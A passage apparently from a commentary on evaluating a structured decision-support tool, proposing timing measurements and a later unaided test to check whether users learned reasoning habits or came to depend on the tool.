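The measured time should include reading, checking records and writing the reason. The physicians spent about 10 to 12 minutes on each case. An owner might be willing to spend that long before cutting all her prices, but not before answering a single complaint. The researchers could report the accuracy gained per extra minute, which would also show whether a short challenge provides most of the full table's benefit.

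Finally, everyone should solve new cases without any tool, immediately and again about a month later. If people who used the structured tool do better than those who never had one, they have learned something, such as asking for a base rate or opening the payment log. If they do worse, they may have come to rely on the tool to think of alternatives. In Benk and Miller's study, people who had explored the evidence without a recommendation improved most at telling real themes from false ones, but they still had the tool during the final test.
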